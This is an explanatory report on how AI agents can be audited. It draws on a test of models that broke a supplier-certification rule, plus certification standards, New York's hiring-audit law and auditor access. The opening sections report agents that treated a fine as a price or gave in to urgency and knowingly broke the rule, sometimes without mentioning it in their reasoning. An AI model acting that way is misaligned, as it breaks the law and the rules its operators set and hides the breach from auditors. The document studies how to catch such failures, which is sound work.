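When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. Adding an unlikely fine of $2,400 cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. In effect, the model began to treat the fine as a price, and breaking the rule was cheaper than following it. With a large fine, its compliance returned to 100%.

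Other sentences in the prompt had similar effects. With the neutral wording and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when the prompt mentioned that another company's agent had been fined. A claim that the purchase was urgent lowered compliance the most, to 9% or less for every model under the same wording and fine. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user requested, brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%.

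The test covered only one simulated purchase. It used mostly open-weight models and did not include the strongest current systems, which may do better. The samples for each combination were also small, so even 25 successes in 25 runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 11%. But a difference as large as that between 100% and 34% is hard to attribute to chance, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

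An agent can pass an auditor's test of a rule and then break the rule when a customer says the money must arrive today. The auditor could add urgent customers to the test, but can't list every sentence that might make the agent break the rule. In this case, a gate would have avoided the problem. A supplier either holds a certificate or doesn't, so ordinary software could have refused the uncertified ones regardless of the deadline.

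The agents' explanations were useful but incomplete evidence. In 96% of about 6,700 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, often while explaining why it was not following it. In the other 4%, it recommended the cheaper supplier without mentioning the rule. An auditor could find those cases by comparing each chosen supplier with the list of certificates, but not by searching the logs for the word "regulation".

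### Certificates and audits of process

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider the effects on people, check its own performance and correct problems. An outside body can certify that it does so. Auditors first review the documents, then examine how staff apply them, and return each year for surveillance audits while the certificate is valid, usually for three years.

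A certificate of this kind is evidence about the bank and only indirectly about the lending agent. Suppose the bank's risk register lists "payment of the wrong amount", rates it medium and gives a clear prompt instruction as the remedy. A manager approves this, staff review incidents every month, and an internal auditor confirms the reviews took place. The outside auditor might question the remedy, but the standard doesn't require a payment cap. If the agent then wrongly sends 50,000 euros, the bank can record the incident, analyse its cause and improve the prompt. It may keep its certificate, because the standard requires this kind of response to failures.

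Nobody can infer an error rate from the process, but it may lead the bank to install a cap before anything goes wrong. If the bank decides against a cap, the process gives an examiner a record of who made that decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of the tool itself when employers use automated tools for hiring or promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. Employers who don't comply face civil penalties.

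The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.4. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes the 0.4 has met its audit duty, although it may well be breaking separate discrimination laws.

Enforcement has been weak too. New York State's Comptroller reviewed the city agency responsible and in December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the agency had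 found one.

The agency had particular trouble where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Published documents don't show whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or doesn't use such a tool. The agency can't tell without looking inside the company, and candidates who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

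### How much access an auditor needs

In its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found a weakness in the model's own refusals that an evaluator with only a customer's access would have missed. OpenAI gave SecureBio versions with all production safeguards, versions with the separate filtering systems switched off, and one with no safeguards in either the model or the surrounding system. The versions with full safeguards refused the test requests throughout, so SecureBio could find the weakness only by testing the model with the filters off.

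If a lending agent's filter blocks 99% of misleading replies, the auditor should also know how often the model produces them, because the filter is customers' only protection if the model often misleads. The auditor needs the applications, the agent's notes and the version of the model that made each decision to test for wrongful rejections. Testing the gate requires the code, the settings and the credentials list, but little or no access to the model.

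Much of the evidence about the model may lie with the supplier. AS 2201 addresses the same problem for companies that use outside firms to process their transactions. The auditor can rely on a report by the supplier's own auditor, but a report that describes controls without testing them is no evidence that they operate effectively. A supplier's brochure about its safety practices gives a bank even less to rely on.

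In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how deep an audit of a leading AI developer went. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such levels would also be useful for banks, because "an independent auditor tested the agent" could mean two days with the public chat or six months with the code and logs.

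Financial auditing has stricter rules for inadequate access. If a company restricts the auditor's work, AS 2201 requires the auditor to withdraw or state that they can't give an opinion. An AI evaluator who didn't get the logs could do the same, instead of publishing a favourable result with the restriction in a footnote.

### The easy and the important

It takes less evidence to show that a control has failed than to show that it works. How much less depends on the method.

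| Method | What a clean result supports | What one failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the gate and matching all payments | No payout exceeded the cap during the period | The rule, a payment path or a change to the software is at fault |
| Testing a random sample of decisions | The failure rate is below a stated bound, for similar cases and the same version | The bound is higher, though the rate may still be acceptable |
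| Inviting people to attack the agent | These people found no way in with the time and access they had | An attack exists, and others may repeat it |
| Auditing the management system | The bank follows the process it describes | The process has a lapse, though the agent may work well |

Auditors may choose the first row because it's easy. They could test the payment cap thoroughly and issue a reassuring report while ignoring the people the agent wrongly rejects. New York's experience makes this more plausible, since checking a website for a document is easier than finding out how an employer selects its staff.

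AS 2201 tells auditors to begin with what could go wrong, concentrate on the areas of highest risk, and gather more evidence as the risk increases. An easy test can free time for a difficult one. If employees approved payouts by hand, an auditor might need to read 300 files, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Checking the gate should take much less time, and the auditor could spend the hours saved on 300 rejected applications.

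Two experienced loan officers could review those applications without knowing the agent's decision. Their judgement isn't a perfect measure of who would have repaid, but their disagreements would show how uncertain it is. The bank could also measure repayment directly by lending small sums to a random selection of rejected applicants. If 80 out of 400 repaid, about 20% of the rejections were mistaken by that measure, with a margin of error of four percentage points. This costs money, and lending rules may prevent the bank from including people who clearly can't afford the loan.

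The worry remains justified in one respect, because "risk" in AS 2201 means the risk of a significant error in the company's accounts. The bank may never recover an excessive payout, but a wrongful rejection leaves almost no trace in the accounts. An auditor could therefore follow the standard and never look at the rejections. Legislators who want rejections checked have to require it, just as the EU's payment rules require auditors to examine the fraud rate itself.
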